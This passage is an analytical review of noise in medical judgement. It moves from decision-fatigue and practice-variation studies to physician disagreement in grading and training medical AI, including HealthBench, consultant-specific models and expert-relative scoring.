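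A researcher could separate occasion noise from the effect of the history by showing each clinician some videos twice with the same history and others twice with different histories. Changes of diagnosis when the history stayed the same would show the occasion noise, and any additional changes when it differed would show the effect of the history.

### Interruptions during surgery

Doctors also make decisions while doing something else. In *Evaluating the effect of distractions in the operating room on clinical decision-making*, Murji, Luketic and colleagues (2016) tested 30 doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology. The trainees studied a list of patients and then removed a fallopian tube on a surgical simulator. Each did this once in quiet and once with a beeping pager and questions about the listed patients, in random order.

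During the interrupted operation, the trainees answered 80% of the questions correctly on average, and 19 of the 30 (63%) made between one and three unsafe decisions. The interruptions may not have caused these decisions. The trainees answered no questions during the quiet operation, so the trial does not show how many unsafe decisions they would have made with nothing else to do. Some of them might not have known the answers.

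The share of trainees who made "at least one" unsafe decision also depends on how many questions they answered. A trainee with a 10% chance of giving an unsafe answer to each question would have a 65% chance of giving at least one in ten questions, but a 27% chance in three.

The trial properly compared quiet and interrupted conditions only for the surgery. Trainees' odds of finishing within the time limit were about 11 times higher when nobody interrupted them, although an estimate from 30 people is very imprecise. Murji and colleagues found no clear difference in average time taken or blood loss. This is reasonable evidence that interruptions can hinder an operation, but it does not show that they make a doctor's clinical decisions noisier. Showing that would have required asking the trainees equally difficult questions in both conditions.

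### Time of day and decision fatigue

Decision fatigue, in which tired doctors increasingly choose whatever takes less effort, would be a more predictable source of occasion noise than a beeping pager. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies that seem to support the idea. Linder and colleagues found that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. Philpot and colleagues reported more opioid prescriptions for low back pain by the end of the day, and Allan and colleagues found that nurses on a medical helpline became more inclined to send callers for emergency care.

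Gutman and colleagues looked for similar patterns in two million visits by Israeli soldiers to 317 military and civilian doctors. They included only days on which a doctor saw at least 20 patients. The table gives the share of visits that led to each decision in the hour starting at each of four times of day. The last two rows cover only visits for the condition named.

| Decision | 8:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 16:00 |
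|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency referral | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from certain duties | 7.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Spinal X-ray for low back pain | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Antibiotics for a respiratory infection | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |

Sick leave fell steadily over the day, while emergency referrals rose towards midday, dropped after lunch and rose again. Gutman and colleagues interpret these changes as signs of decision fatigue. However, they had chosen to study antibiotics and X-rays because earlier research suggested that tired doctors would order more of them, and neither increased.

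The fatigue explanation can also fit opposite results. Fatigue supposedly leads doctors to give patients what they want when they prescribe more antibiotics in the afternoon, but to refuse when they grant less sick leave. Unless researchers say in advance which option a tired doctor will find easier, they can count almost any trend over the day as support.

A more basic problem is that these studies compare different patients. Gutman and colleagues adjusted for each doctor's usual rate of decisions, but they don't describe adjusting for differences between soldiers who came at different times. A soldier who wakes up with a fever has good reason to go to the clinic at eight, and someone who comes at four has little of the working day left to take off. Sick leave could therefore fall over the day even if every doctor applied the same standard throughout.

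A change in the mix of patients can look like an effect of fatigue. Suppose that a helpline nurse gives the highest urgency rating to half of the callers with chest pain and a tenth of everyone else, at any hour. In the morning, 10 of every 100 callers have chest pain, so 5 of them and 9 of the others get the highest rating, a total of 14%. In the evening, ordinary clinics are closed and people with minor problems are more willing to wait, so 25 of every 100 callers have chest pain. The nurse now gives the highest rating to 20% of callers, even though the nurse rates each group the same way as in the morning.

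### A test where shifts overlap

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem by using the records of a Swedish medical helpline. Nurses there rate each call on a five-point scale, from "wait" to "immediately". The raw figures resembled those of the invented helpline. Nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. But in the early afternoon the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, and calls from the same queue go to whichever nurse is free.

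During the overlap, nurses on the morning shift had been working for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, compared with just over half an hour and about four calls for those on the afternoon shift. Both groups should have received equally serious calls on average, so differences between callers would be unlikely to explain a difference in ratings. The team predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings and would more often fall back on the rating they usually gave to that type of call. A journal accepted the plan before the team had access to the new data, which prevented them from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

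The results supported neither prediction. In 9,648 calls during the overlap, the tired nurses' ratings were only 0.07 of a point higher, and they were about as likely as the fresh nurses to use their usual rating. The team also compared calls before and after breaks, using only busy periods with at least five calls both before and after the break. Ratings were slightly lower before the break, the opposite of the effect expected from decision fatigue.

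Andersson and colleagues report that their data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This ratio overstates the evidence against a small effect. The calculation compared "no effect" with a hypothesis that treated ten-point shifts as quite plausible, although the scale spans only four points. Almost any realistic result would count against that hypothesis. A hypothesis limited to shifts of a fraction of a point would have fit the overlap ratings about as well as "no effect" did.

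For the overlap, the data are compatible with effects from zero to about 0.15 of a point. Persson and colleagues had found that orthopaedic surgeons scheduled about 40% of their first patients in a half-day of appointments for an operation, but only about 20% of their last. Before the study, the team had aimed to detect an effect half as large as that one, and the top of the range is about half of their target. Fatigue may therefore have made the nurses slightly more cautious, but it can't have had an effect close to the one reported for the surgeons.

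Persson also worked on the helpline study, so the two results do not come from rival research groups, but they concern different kinds of work. The Swedish nurses use a computer system that guides them through each caller's symptoms, which may keep their ratings steady when they are tired. Surgeons deciding whether to operate usually have no equivalent. The helpline result is therefore stronger evidence against Allan and colleagues' finding, which also concerned nurses answering calls, than against a fatigue effect among surgeons.

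## Differences between doctors in records of real care

Tests with slides, scans and written cases can measure noise precisely, but researchers need medical records to see how differently doctors treat the patients who come to them. In the early 1970s John Wennberg, who ran a state health programme in Vermont, went from hospital to hospital with his staff to collect data on operations and other procedures. He and Alan Gittelsohn reported in *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973) that neighbouring communities differed widely in the care people received, its cost and the resources available.

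The contrast was greatest for tonsillectomy, the removal of the tonsils. Dentzer (1991), in *Doctor Wennberg's Uncertainty Principle*, reports that 7% of people under 16 had the operation in Middlebury, compared with 65% in Morrisville. Wennberg lived on the line between two other towns, Waterbury and Stowe. According to Mahar, in *Braveheart*, 20% of children in Waterbury had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, compared with 70% in Stowe, ten miles away.

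Five local doctors performed Morrisville's tonsillectomies. They thought the operation was good medicine and did not know they were unusual. When Wennberg's team showed them the figures, they looked into the research and vowed to operate less. A noise audit of the five might have found very little noise, because they all seem to have favoured the operation. Their habit stood out only in comparison with doctors elsewhere.

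Rates of hernia repair and of hospital stays for heart attack or stroke were similar from place to place, but rates of hysterectomy and back surgery varied about as much as tonsillectomy rates. A town could also have a high rate of one operation and a low rate of another, and when a surgeon moved, the pattern moved too. Wennberg and Gittelsohn called this a "surgical signature". It is a form of stable pattern noise, since the surgeon is more inclined than colleagues to do some operations and less inclined to do others.

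Communities with more surgeons and hospital beds had more surgery. Wennberg and Gittelsohn could not say whether these communities had too much or the others too little, because few studies had compared how patients fared with and without the operations. Nearly four decades later, Wennberg (2011) argued in *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice* that much of the variation between American regions was unwarranted because neither illness nor patients' preferences explained it.

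That argument depends on ruling out differences in illness. Francis Moore, a Harvard surgeon, complained in 1977 that politicians were using Wennberg's work to prove that surgeons' whims and finances, rather than the needs of the population, set the level of surgery. Need is an unlikely explanation for Morrisville, where the children would have had to be about nine times as prone to bad tonsils as those in Middlebury. But most differences between doctors are far smaller, and a doctor who admits 20% more patients than a colleague may see sicker people.

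### Patients who see whoever is on shift

Studies of emergency departments can avoid this problem because people with chest pain don't usually choose their doctor there. They see whoever is on shift and free, so over several hundred patients each doctor should get much the same mix of mild and serious cases. Researchers call this near-random assignment. Smulowitz, who studied admissions from emergency departments, told Today's Hospitalist that patients in his data were essentially randomly distributed across the doctors.

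*Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department* lists infections and loss of everyday abilities among the risks of admitting patients unnecessarily, and worsening disease or death among the risks of sending them home too soon.

Coussens and Ly (2024), in *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality*, examined about 2.1 million visits to 2,098 doctors in the emergency departments of 105 American veterans' hospitals. The patients had come with chest pain, shortness of breath or abdominal pain between 2011 and 2019. Even in an emergency department, patients are not assigned to doctors perfectly at random, because a doctor may work mostly at night or in the rooms set aside for mild cases. Coussens and Ly therefore predicted each patient's chance of admission from the hospital, the time and date of the visit, the room,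 the patient's age and sex, and the urgency rating given on arrival. They then compared each doctor's decisions with these predictions. If 176 of a doctor's 400 patients were predicted to be admitted and the doctor admitted 216, the excess is 40 patients, or 10 percentage points.

The table compares doctors at the 10th and 90th percentiles for how readily they admit patients.

| Patients with chest pain | Doctor at the 10th percentile | Doctor at the 90th percentile |
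|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 32.6% | 56.6% |
| Of those admitted, home within 24 hours | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| Radiology tests per visit | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Laboratory tests per visit | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Days in hospital over the next 30 days | 1.54 | 1.96 |

Even if every doctor had the same standard, admission rates would differ somewhat by luck, because some doctors would happen to see more patients who needed a bed. But the doctors had on average at least 380 chest pain visits each. With that many visits, luck alone would put the 10th and 90th percentiles only about 7 percentage points apart, and the actual gap was 24 points.

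Differences between patients are also an unlikely explanation. Coussens and Ly left a score based on each patient's pre-existing illnesses out of their predictions so that they could use it as a check, and it showed no relation to how readily the doctor admitted people. The check is incomplete because the score doesn't measure the severity of the problem that brought the patient in, such as chest pain.

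Doctors who admitted more patients with chest pain also tended to admit more with shortness of breath (a correlation of 0.73). Unlike the surgical signatures in New England, this variation is mainly level noise. Differences between doctors explained 9.3% of the variation in admissions for chest pain and 3.0% for abdominal pain. For chest pain, that was about twice as much as the urgency rating explained.

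Coussens and Ly found that the extra admissions did not lead to fewer deaths within a week, a month or a year. Some of the extra patients may not have needed a bed. Based on the figures in the table, the high-admitting doctor would admit 240 more of every 1,000 people with chest pain, and about 95 of those extra stays would last less than a day. Most of them, about 145, would be longer.

The study could have missed a small survival benefit. About 13 in every 1,000 patients with chest pain died within 30 days, and a rough calculation from the published correlation suggests that the high-admitting doctor might prevent one of those deaths without the study detecting it. That would be one death prevented for every 240 extra admissions, which some patients and hospitals would consider worthwhile. Coussens and Ly also note that admission may have benefits other than survival, such as reassurance.

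Doctors who admit more patients might not be able to admit fewer safely. They may be worse at telling who is in danger, and may match their colleagues' death rate only by admitting more people. Coussens and Ly suggest that doctors with low admission rates may be better at distinguishing serious from less serious illness. They also suggest that doctors may differ in how well they tolerate uncertainty, how much risk they think justifies admission, or how much they worry about follow-up after discharge. Their data can't separate these explanations.

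### Opioids after an emergency visit

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Opioid-prescribing patterns of emergency physicians and risk of long-term use*, made the same kind of comparison for opioids, a treatment with a known danger. They studied people on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, who visited an emergency department between 2008 and 2011 and had received no opioid prescription in the previous six months. Within each hospital, they compared the quarter of doctors who prescribed opioids most often with the quarter who prescribed them least. The frequent prescribers treated 161,951 patients and the infrequent prescribers 215,678.

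The patients of frequent and infrequent opioid prescribers were similar, including in their diagnoses, but 24.1% of those who saw a frequent prescriber received an opioid, compared with 7.3% of the others. The odds of long-term opioid use were 30% higher among the frequent prescribers' patients (95% confidence interval 23% to 37%). In a summary of the study, Rastegar adds that these patients had slightly higher odds of a hospital visit for a fall or fracture over the next year. The infrequent prescribers' patients were no more likely to come back soon afterwards with untreated pain, so their doctors do not seem to have undertreated it.

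The gap between 7.3% and 24.1% may be larger than the lasting differences between the doctors. Sorting doctors by their recorded rates puts some in the top or bottom quarter by luck, and the effect is large when each has few patients. If every doctor had a 15% chance of prescribing an opioid to any given patient, and each saw only 20 patients, the top quarter would still average about 25% and the bottom quarter about 6%. Coussens and Ly limited this problem by leaving out doctors with fewer than 100 visits for the complaint in question.

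When patients are assigned to doctors almost at random, researchers can tell whether the doctor a patient saw affected the outcome, but not which of the doctor's habits was responsible. In the veterans' hospitals, doctors who admitted more people also ordered more tests. Doctors who often prescribe opioids may also give different advice or arrange different follow-up. The prescription is the most plausible cause of the extra long-term use, since the patients had not been taking opioids before, but it may not be the only one.

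### Skill and willingness to diagnose

Two doctors who see similar patients may diagnose a disease at different rates because one needs less evidence to diagnose it, or because one is worse at recognising it. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, worked out how to tell these two causes apart. They studied radiologists in American veterans' hospitals looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays.

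In a hypothetical example, two radiologists each read the X-rays of 1,000 patients. The patients were assigned almost at random, so the two groups are similar, and 100 patients in each have pneumonia.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as pneumonia | 120 | 180 |
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 30 | 100 |
| Healthy and cleared | 870 | 800 |

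Suppose each reader mentally scores every X-ray for how suspicious it looks and flags those above a threshold. If reader A lowered the threshold, A would flag the same 120 patients plus some others, and so would miss the same number of ill patients or fewer. Reader B flags 60 more patients than A but misses 10 more ill ones, so a lower threshold can't be the whole explanation. B's scores must also be worse at separating the ill from the healthy.

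Hospital records contain only part of this table. When a radiologist flags pneumonia, the patient usually gets antibiotics, and nobody finds out whether the diagnosis was right. But missed cases often come to light, because the patient returns within days and another doctor diagnoses pneumonia. A researcher would therefore know how many patients each reader flagged and roughly how many each missed, which is enough to compare them. Both groups contain the same number of ill patients, so B's 10 extra misses mean 10 fewer correct flags. Since B flagged 60 more patients than A, B must have raised 70 more false alarms. This holds whether each group contains 100 ill patients or 150.

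The calculation fails if the groups differ. If 200 of B's patients had been ill, B could have flagged 180 of them, missed 20 and raised no false alarms. B would then have missed the same share of ill patients as A and would be the better reader.

Chan and colleagues found that the real radiologists were more like the pair in the table. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more of it. Chan and colleagues used a statistical model of how radiologists reach a decision to estimate that differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses. The 39% depends on the model, but the basic argument about flags and misses doesn't. Some of the "missed" patients will have caught pneumonia after the X-ray, but near-random assignment should spread them evenly among the radiologists.

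Radiologists' skill also affects how willing they are to diagnose. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than giving somebody unnecessary antibiotics, so a radiologist who often can't tell whether an X-ray shows pneumonia has good reason to flag more patients. A difference in threshold is called level noise, while misjudging particular X-rays in ways that colleagues do not is called pattern noise. Reader B's high rate may therefore be level noise that is partly a sensible response to B's own pattern noise.

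This matters to a hospital that wants to require all its readers to diagnose at the same rate. Suppose it tells reader B to flag only 120 patients. B drops the 60 flags that seem least certain, and 10 of those 60 patients turn out to be ill.

| | Reader A | Reader B before the order | Reader B after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Healthy and flagged | 30 | 100 | 50 |

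The order has removed the level noise and halved B's false alarms, but B now misses three times as many ill patients as A. If they had both read the same 1,000 X-rays, they would still disagree about at least 40. Telling A to flag 180 patients would work no better, because A has missed only 10 ill patients and at least 50 of the 60 new flags would be false alarms. Chan and colleagues concluded that policies to improve skill would do more good than a uniform decision rule.

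Currie and Macleod (2018) reached a similar conclusion about doctors who choose between more and less intensive procedures. Doctors whose decisions depended more on information about the patient's condition had better results. In their model, better diagnosis reduces the number of intensive procedures but helps all patients, because the procedures go to the people who need them. They found that doctors used the same information in different ways, and saw no reason to presume market forces alone, such as price changes, would solve the problem.

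### Variation that patients may want

Some differences in the records have good reasons, most obviously patients' preferences. In the 1980s, Wennberg and his colleagues studied surgery for a noncancerous enlargement of the prostate that makes it difficult to urinate. In some Maine communities, more than half of men had the operation by age 85, compared with 15% in others. Some local urologists thought that operating early prevented dangerous kidney and urinary tract disease, while others thought that most men could safely wait.

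The researchers built a computer model to compare immediate surgery with waiting. For a 70-year-old, it predicted that immediate surgery would shorten life by about a month on average. When the model included the relief of symptoms, surgery added nearly three months of good-quality life. The predicted loss of life undermined the case for surgery as prevention, but it did not show that every man should wait, because some men hardly minded severe symptoms while others minded mild ones a great deal. About a quarter of those who had surgery suffered side effects, including infections and, less often, incontinence.

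Wennberg's team made an interactive video to explain the choice. In Denver, 284 men with the condition watched it, and all but about 30 decided to wait. Dentzer gives no figure for similar men who had not seen the video, so it isn't clear how many of the 284 changed their minds because of it.

Preferences explain differences between individual men better than differences between towns. If a fifth of the men in each of two towns would choose surgery once they understood it, the towns should have similar surgery rates. Preferences could explain a large gap only if many more men in one town wanted the operation. Wennberg and a colleague, Floyd Fowler, interviewed people around Vermont to look for such differences. They found no evidence that patients in one town were demanding procedures that people elsewhere turned down.

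Wennberg later divided care into three categories, because a difference in rates means something different in each. He describes them in Wennberg (2005), *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*, and his 2011 article.

| Category | What it covers | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective care | Treatment whose benefits far outweigh its risks | Regular blood tests for people with diabetes | Patients who need it do not get it |
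| Preference-sensitive care | Treatment with trade-offs that depend on the patient's values | Surgery for an enlarged prostate | The doctor's opinion replaces the patient's |
| Supply-sensitive care | Care whose use rises with the number of beds and doctors | Hospital stays for long-term illness | People receive more because more is available |

The right rate for effective care is 100% of the patients who need it, so a hospital can find problems without comparing its doctors, by looking for eligible patients who didn't get the treatment. No one can set a correct rate in advance for preference-sensitive care. Two doctors with the same rate of prostate surgery could both be serving their patients badly if they operate on the men who would rather wait and send home the men who want the operation.

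The effect of local supply is harder to judge, because a doctor in a town with no clinic to see a patient the next morning may be right to admit someone whom a city doctor would send home. But Wennberg (1982), in *Variations in Medical Care among Small Areas*, argued that the amount of hospital treatment in a community depended more on the number of doctors there, their specialties and the procedures they favoured than on the residents' health. Local resources can't explain much of the variation that Coussens and Ly found, because they compared doctors working in the same emergency department.

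Doctors also differ because nobody knows which treatment is best. Fahed and colleagues made this point about strokes, and doctors in the 1970s used it to defend the variation in tonsillectomy. Wennberg replied that this defence, "while explaining the past, cannot justify the future", and called tonsillectomy a large, uncontrolled experiment. Doctors learn very little when treatment varies by habit, as it did between Stowe and Waterbury, because nobody has planned the comparison. A randomised trial would have exposed children to the same uncertainty, but it would also have shown which treatment was better.

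Doctors' beliefs seem to matter more than patients' wishes. Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, gave written cases to American doctors, asked patients what care they would want, and compared the answers with Medicare spending in each region. Patients' preferences explained relatively little of the regional variation once the researchers took doctors' beliefs into account. They linked up to 35% of Medicare's end-of-life spending, and 12% of its spending overall, to doctors' beliefs that clinical evidence did not support.

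This also suggests that doctors' answers to written cases are somewhat related to the care they provide. The direction of the effect is less certain. Doctors who believe in intensive treatment may drive up spending in their region, but working among plentiful beds and specialists may also lead doctors to believe in intensive treatment. Neither explanation involves a difference in what patients need.

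### No patient appears twice

Records show one decision about each visit but not what another doctor would have decided, which limits how much noise they can show. In Coussens and Ly's study, a doctor at the 10th percentile admits about 33 of every 100 patients with chest pain, and one at the 90th admits about 57. If both saw the same 100 people, they would disagree about at least 24 of them, and about 89 if they admitted entirely different patients.

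Researchers can narrow this range by comparing rates for particular kinds of patient, as Coussens and Ly did for each complaint. But two people with chest pain who have the same age and urgency rating may still differ in ways that matter.

Records also cannot isolate occasion noise, because a patient who comes back a week later is a week further into the illness, and the doctor may have new test results. Which doctor the patient saw explained less than 10% of the variation in admissions for chest pain, but the rest combines pattern noise and occasion noise with real differences between patients. English breast screening is unusual among sources of routine data because two readers judge the same mammogram.

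## Physicians' ratings used to train and test medical AI

The ratings that AI developers collect often include several physicians' judgements of the same thing, unlike most hospital records. Developers pay for these ratings because they need to know whether their systems' medical answers are good.

Older medical software was easier to check than chatbots are. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1.4 million patients. The records showed who had died or had a complication, so the developers could compare each prediction with what happened. Photographs of the retina have no such recorded outcome, so the developers of a program for detecting diabetic eye disease compared its readings with the majority decision of at least seven eye specialists. Many differently worded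 replies to a health question could be equally good, so somebody has to read a chatbot's reply and judge whether it is correct, complete and safe.

Developers train medical AI models on physicians' ratings, so a model may pick up one doctor's habits. They also test models by comparing their answers with physicians' ratings, so a model's score may depend on which doctors did the rating.

### 60,896 judgements of AI answers

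HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests how well AI models answer health questions. Graders check each answer against written criteria covering, for example, emergency referrals and whether the answer asks for missing information. Physicians graded many of these answers so that researchers could see how much the physicians agreed.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements that 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case paired one AI answer with one criterion, and the physicians judged whether the answer met it. They said yes 77% of the time and disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the cases.

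A statistical model then divided the variance in the judgements into three parts.

| Source | Share of the variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say yes more often than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Physicians say yes more often for some criteria than for others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

The physicians' 2.4% is level noise, and it is very small. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Finding and retraining the strictest and most lenient graders would therefore do almost nothing to reduce disagreement.

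### What the remainder contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as pattern noise, including occasion noise. But their model has no term for the case, so that figure also includes real differences between the AI answers.

Suppose two physicians judge whether each of two answers tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance. The first answer does and the second does not, and both physicians grade them accordingly. Each physician says yes half the time, and there is only one criterion, so differences between physicians or between criteria explain none of the variance. The model would put all of it in the remainder, although the physicians agree completely and none of it is noise.

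The published totals allow a rough estimate of the noise, which the paper does not give. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and 77% of the judgements are yes, their total variance is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. The noise variance is half the average squared difference between two physicians' judgements of the same case. The squared difference is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is the disagreement rate, 0.225. The noise variance is therefore 0.1125, about 64% of the total. The other 36% comes from real differences between the cases.

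The formula for kappa gives the same result. Two physicians who each said yes at random 77% of the time would agree on 64.6% of cases. The real physicians agreed on 77.5%, so their agreement beyond chance is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. (Both calculations treat every case as having two graders. About 6% had more, which makes a split slightly more likely, so the true share of noise may be a point or two lower.)

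The criterion's 15.8% also includes some noise. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for physicians who are strict or lenient about particular criteria, the criterion's share fell by half. The half it lost, about 8% of the total variance, looks like stable pattern noise, since a physician who is strict about emergency referrals will probably be strict about them next week too. Subtracting this 8% and the 2.4% of level noise from 64% leaves about 54%, which must be in the 81.8% remainder. On this estimate, roughly two thirds of the remainder is noise.

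The paper's main conclusion still holds after the correction, because pattern noise is still far larger than level noise. Borgohain and Mariathas had no repeat gradings, so they could only guess at the share of occasion noise. They suggest 20–40% of the remainder, based on the breast pathologists who often changed their minds about atypia. That may be too low if graders are like those pathologists, for whom occasion noise seems to have made up at least 70% of all noise.

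### Missing information and medical ambiguity

Physicians had separately labelled some HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The table shows how often the graders disagreed about answers to each kind of question.

| Type of question | Cases | Graders disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

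Among the HealthBench physicians, missing or unclear information raised the odds of disagreement 2.55 times, while ambiguity in the medicine itself left the odds almost unchanged. In the surveys of strokes and brain aneurysms, however, doctors were divided over treatments whose merits nobody knew. Both findings can hold because the HealthBench physicians were judging AI answers rather than choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat an aneurysm differently can still agree that an AI answer explains the uncertainty well.

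Graders may fill gaps in a question differently. If a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a baby and another a ten-year-old, so they will want different advice. Physicians can also disagree about whether information is missing. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists checked the labels on 50 cases from a test of AI advice about cancer treatment. One agreed with all 50 labels and the other with 34. The 16 labels that the second oncologist rejected included nine of the ten that read "insufficient information".

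The HealthBench comparison doesn't prove that missing information caused the extra disagreement. It did not adjust for which criteria were being graded, and graders disagreed most often, in 30% of cases, about criteria on seeking context. If answers to incomplete questions were more often graded on whether they asked for more details, graders may have disagreed more because that criterion is hard to judge. A better test would add the missing details to a random half of the questions and have physicians grade the new answers.

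Even if missing information is a cause, it explains little of the disagreement. The uncertainty labels accounted for only about 3% of the variation in whether graders disagreed, and graders still disagreed on 13% of cases with no uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disagreement from the full text of the question, answer and criterion, and did no better than chance. A developer who wants extra opinions on the contentious cases therefore can't easily identify them beforehand.

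### Models trained on different doctors

An earlier experiment shows what can happen when a model learns from a single doctor. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had rated the same 60 sets of patient readings on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable circulation). The readings covered six variables, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs.

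Researchers trained 11 models, each on one consultant's labels, and ran them all on 2,600 records from a different set of intensive-care patients. The average kappa across pairs of models was 0.255, and for the worst pair it was about zero. The same patient would therefore often have received a different rating depending on whose labels had trained the model.

The models reproduced some of the consultants' rating patterns. One consultant gave the middle rating, C, to 2 of the 60 cases and E to 6, while another gave C to 22 and E to only 1. On the new patients, the first consultant's model gave C to 1.4% and E to 11.2%, while the second consultant's model gave C to 12.5% and E to 1.5%.

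A trained model of this kind gives the same answer whenever it receives the same readings, so it has no occasion noise. But it can make a consultant's level and pattern noise permanent. If a hospital used only one of the 11 models, an audit would find no noise in the model's ratings, but the consultant's peculiarities would have become the hospital's bias.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much the consultants themselves differed. Sixty examples are very few for training a model to predict five ratings from six measurements, so changing a few labels could alter a model considerably. The models also reproduced their own consultants' labels poorly, matching them between 50% and 77% of the time.

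Developers often deal with disagreement between clinicians by training one model on the majority label for each case. Sylolypavan and colleagues found that such a model classified only about 25% of new patients correctly. When they took the majority vote from only the consultants whose labels had been easiest to learn, the resulting model classified 44% correctly. They concluded that developers should check whether a model can reproduce each expert's labels before combining the labels.

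This conclusion is weaker than the two percentages suggest. Every patient in the test either left intensive care alive or died within the hour. The team counted only A as correct for the first group and only E for the second, so a rating of B, C or D was always wrong. Majority votes tend to avoid extreme ratings, so the test put the full vote at a disadvantage. When the team used five hours of readings and a more generous rule for what counted as A or E, the selective vote was only slightly better. Selecting for labels that are easy to learn could also exclude a consultant who weighs the evidence in a complicated but sensible way.

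Developers of large language models often ask people, including physicians, to rate or compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. When raters disagree, developers usually average their ratings. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether averaging makes sense in mental health. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers on eight factors, using the same instructions and scoring guide.

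Intraclass correlations for the three psychiatrists' ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, so at most 30% of the variation in the ratings came from real differences between the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Unlike the HealthBench graders, they also showed considerable level noise, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one gave priority to safety, another to keeping the person engaged, and the third to the person's culture.

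Averaging can completely hide such differences. Suppose one AI answer immediately gives a distressed user a crisis number and another first asks about their feelings. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might rate the answers 5 and 1, while a colleague who values engagement rates them 1 and 5. Both answers average 3, so a model trained on the averages would learn to treat them as equally good, although each psychiatrist thinks one is much better than the other.

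Jafari and colleagues argue that this disagreement is not noise, because each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy. But systematic differences still count as noise if the ratings should have matched. Whether they should match is a question about good care, which more ratings cannot settle. The average rating of 300 psychiatrists would be very stable but might still describe an approach that few of them would take.

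Clinicians do not always disagree this much about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated how chatbots responded to simulated users at risk of suicide, with an inter-rater reliability of about 0.77. They sorted specific aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it guided the user towards human care, into categories that included "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The two studies used different conversations, scales and statistics, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the higher one suggests that experts can sometimes agree on this subject.

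### Scoring an AI against doctors who disagree

Disagreement among physicians also limits the score that even a perfect AI can reach. Suppose an AI grader always gives the answer that most physicians would give, and a developer compares it with one physician at a time. The HealthBench physicians had a disagreement rate of 22.5%, and the grader's score would depend on how that disagreement was spread across cases. If the physicians were unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly split on the other 45%, the grader would match a given physician 77.5% of the time. If every case divided them 87 to 13, it would match a physician 87% of the time. Since 94% of the cases had only two physician graders, it is impossible to tell from the data which pattern is closer to the truth.

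The choice of reference can matter even more. Suppose an AI and a second panel of doctors each agree with a first panel on 70% of yes-or-no cases. If the AI and the second panel disagree with the first on the same cases, they agree with each other on every case. If they disagree with it on entirely different cases, they agree with each other on only 40% of cases.

Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, proposed comparing an AI with several experts at once:

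relative score = average agreement between the AI and the experts / average agreement between the experts

Seven physicians read 360 text-chat consultations in which people played the patients, and each physician gave three possible diagnoses. Each AI model's score measures its agreement with these physicians, and a score of 1 means that the model agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. On the first diagnosis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.15, GPT-4o 1.13 and Llama-405B 0.88. These models are no longer current, but the method can be applied to any model.

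The team also proposed a more lenient test, which divides the AI's agreement with the expert it matches best by the agreement between the two experts who agree least. This test is too easy to pass. All eight models passed it on the first diagnosis, including three that scored only 0.88 on the ordinary version.

An AI can get a relative score above 1 by consistently giving the typical answer, without being a better diagnostician than the physicians. Suppose that for every patient, 70% of physicians choose diagnosis A and 30% choose diagnosis B. Two physicians picked at random will agree 58% of the time. An AI that always chooses A will agree with 70% of them and score 70 / 58, or 1.21, even if every patient has B and the AI is always wrong. In half of the chats, the person playing the patient had been given a disease beforehand, so Kopanichuk and colleagues could also have checked accuracy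 in those chats.

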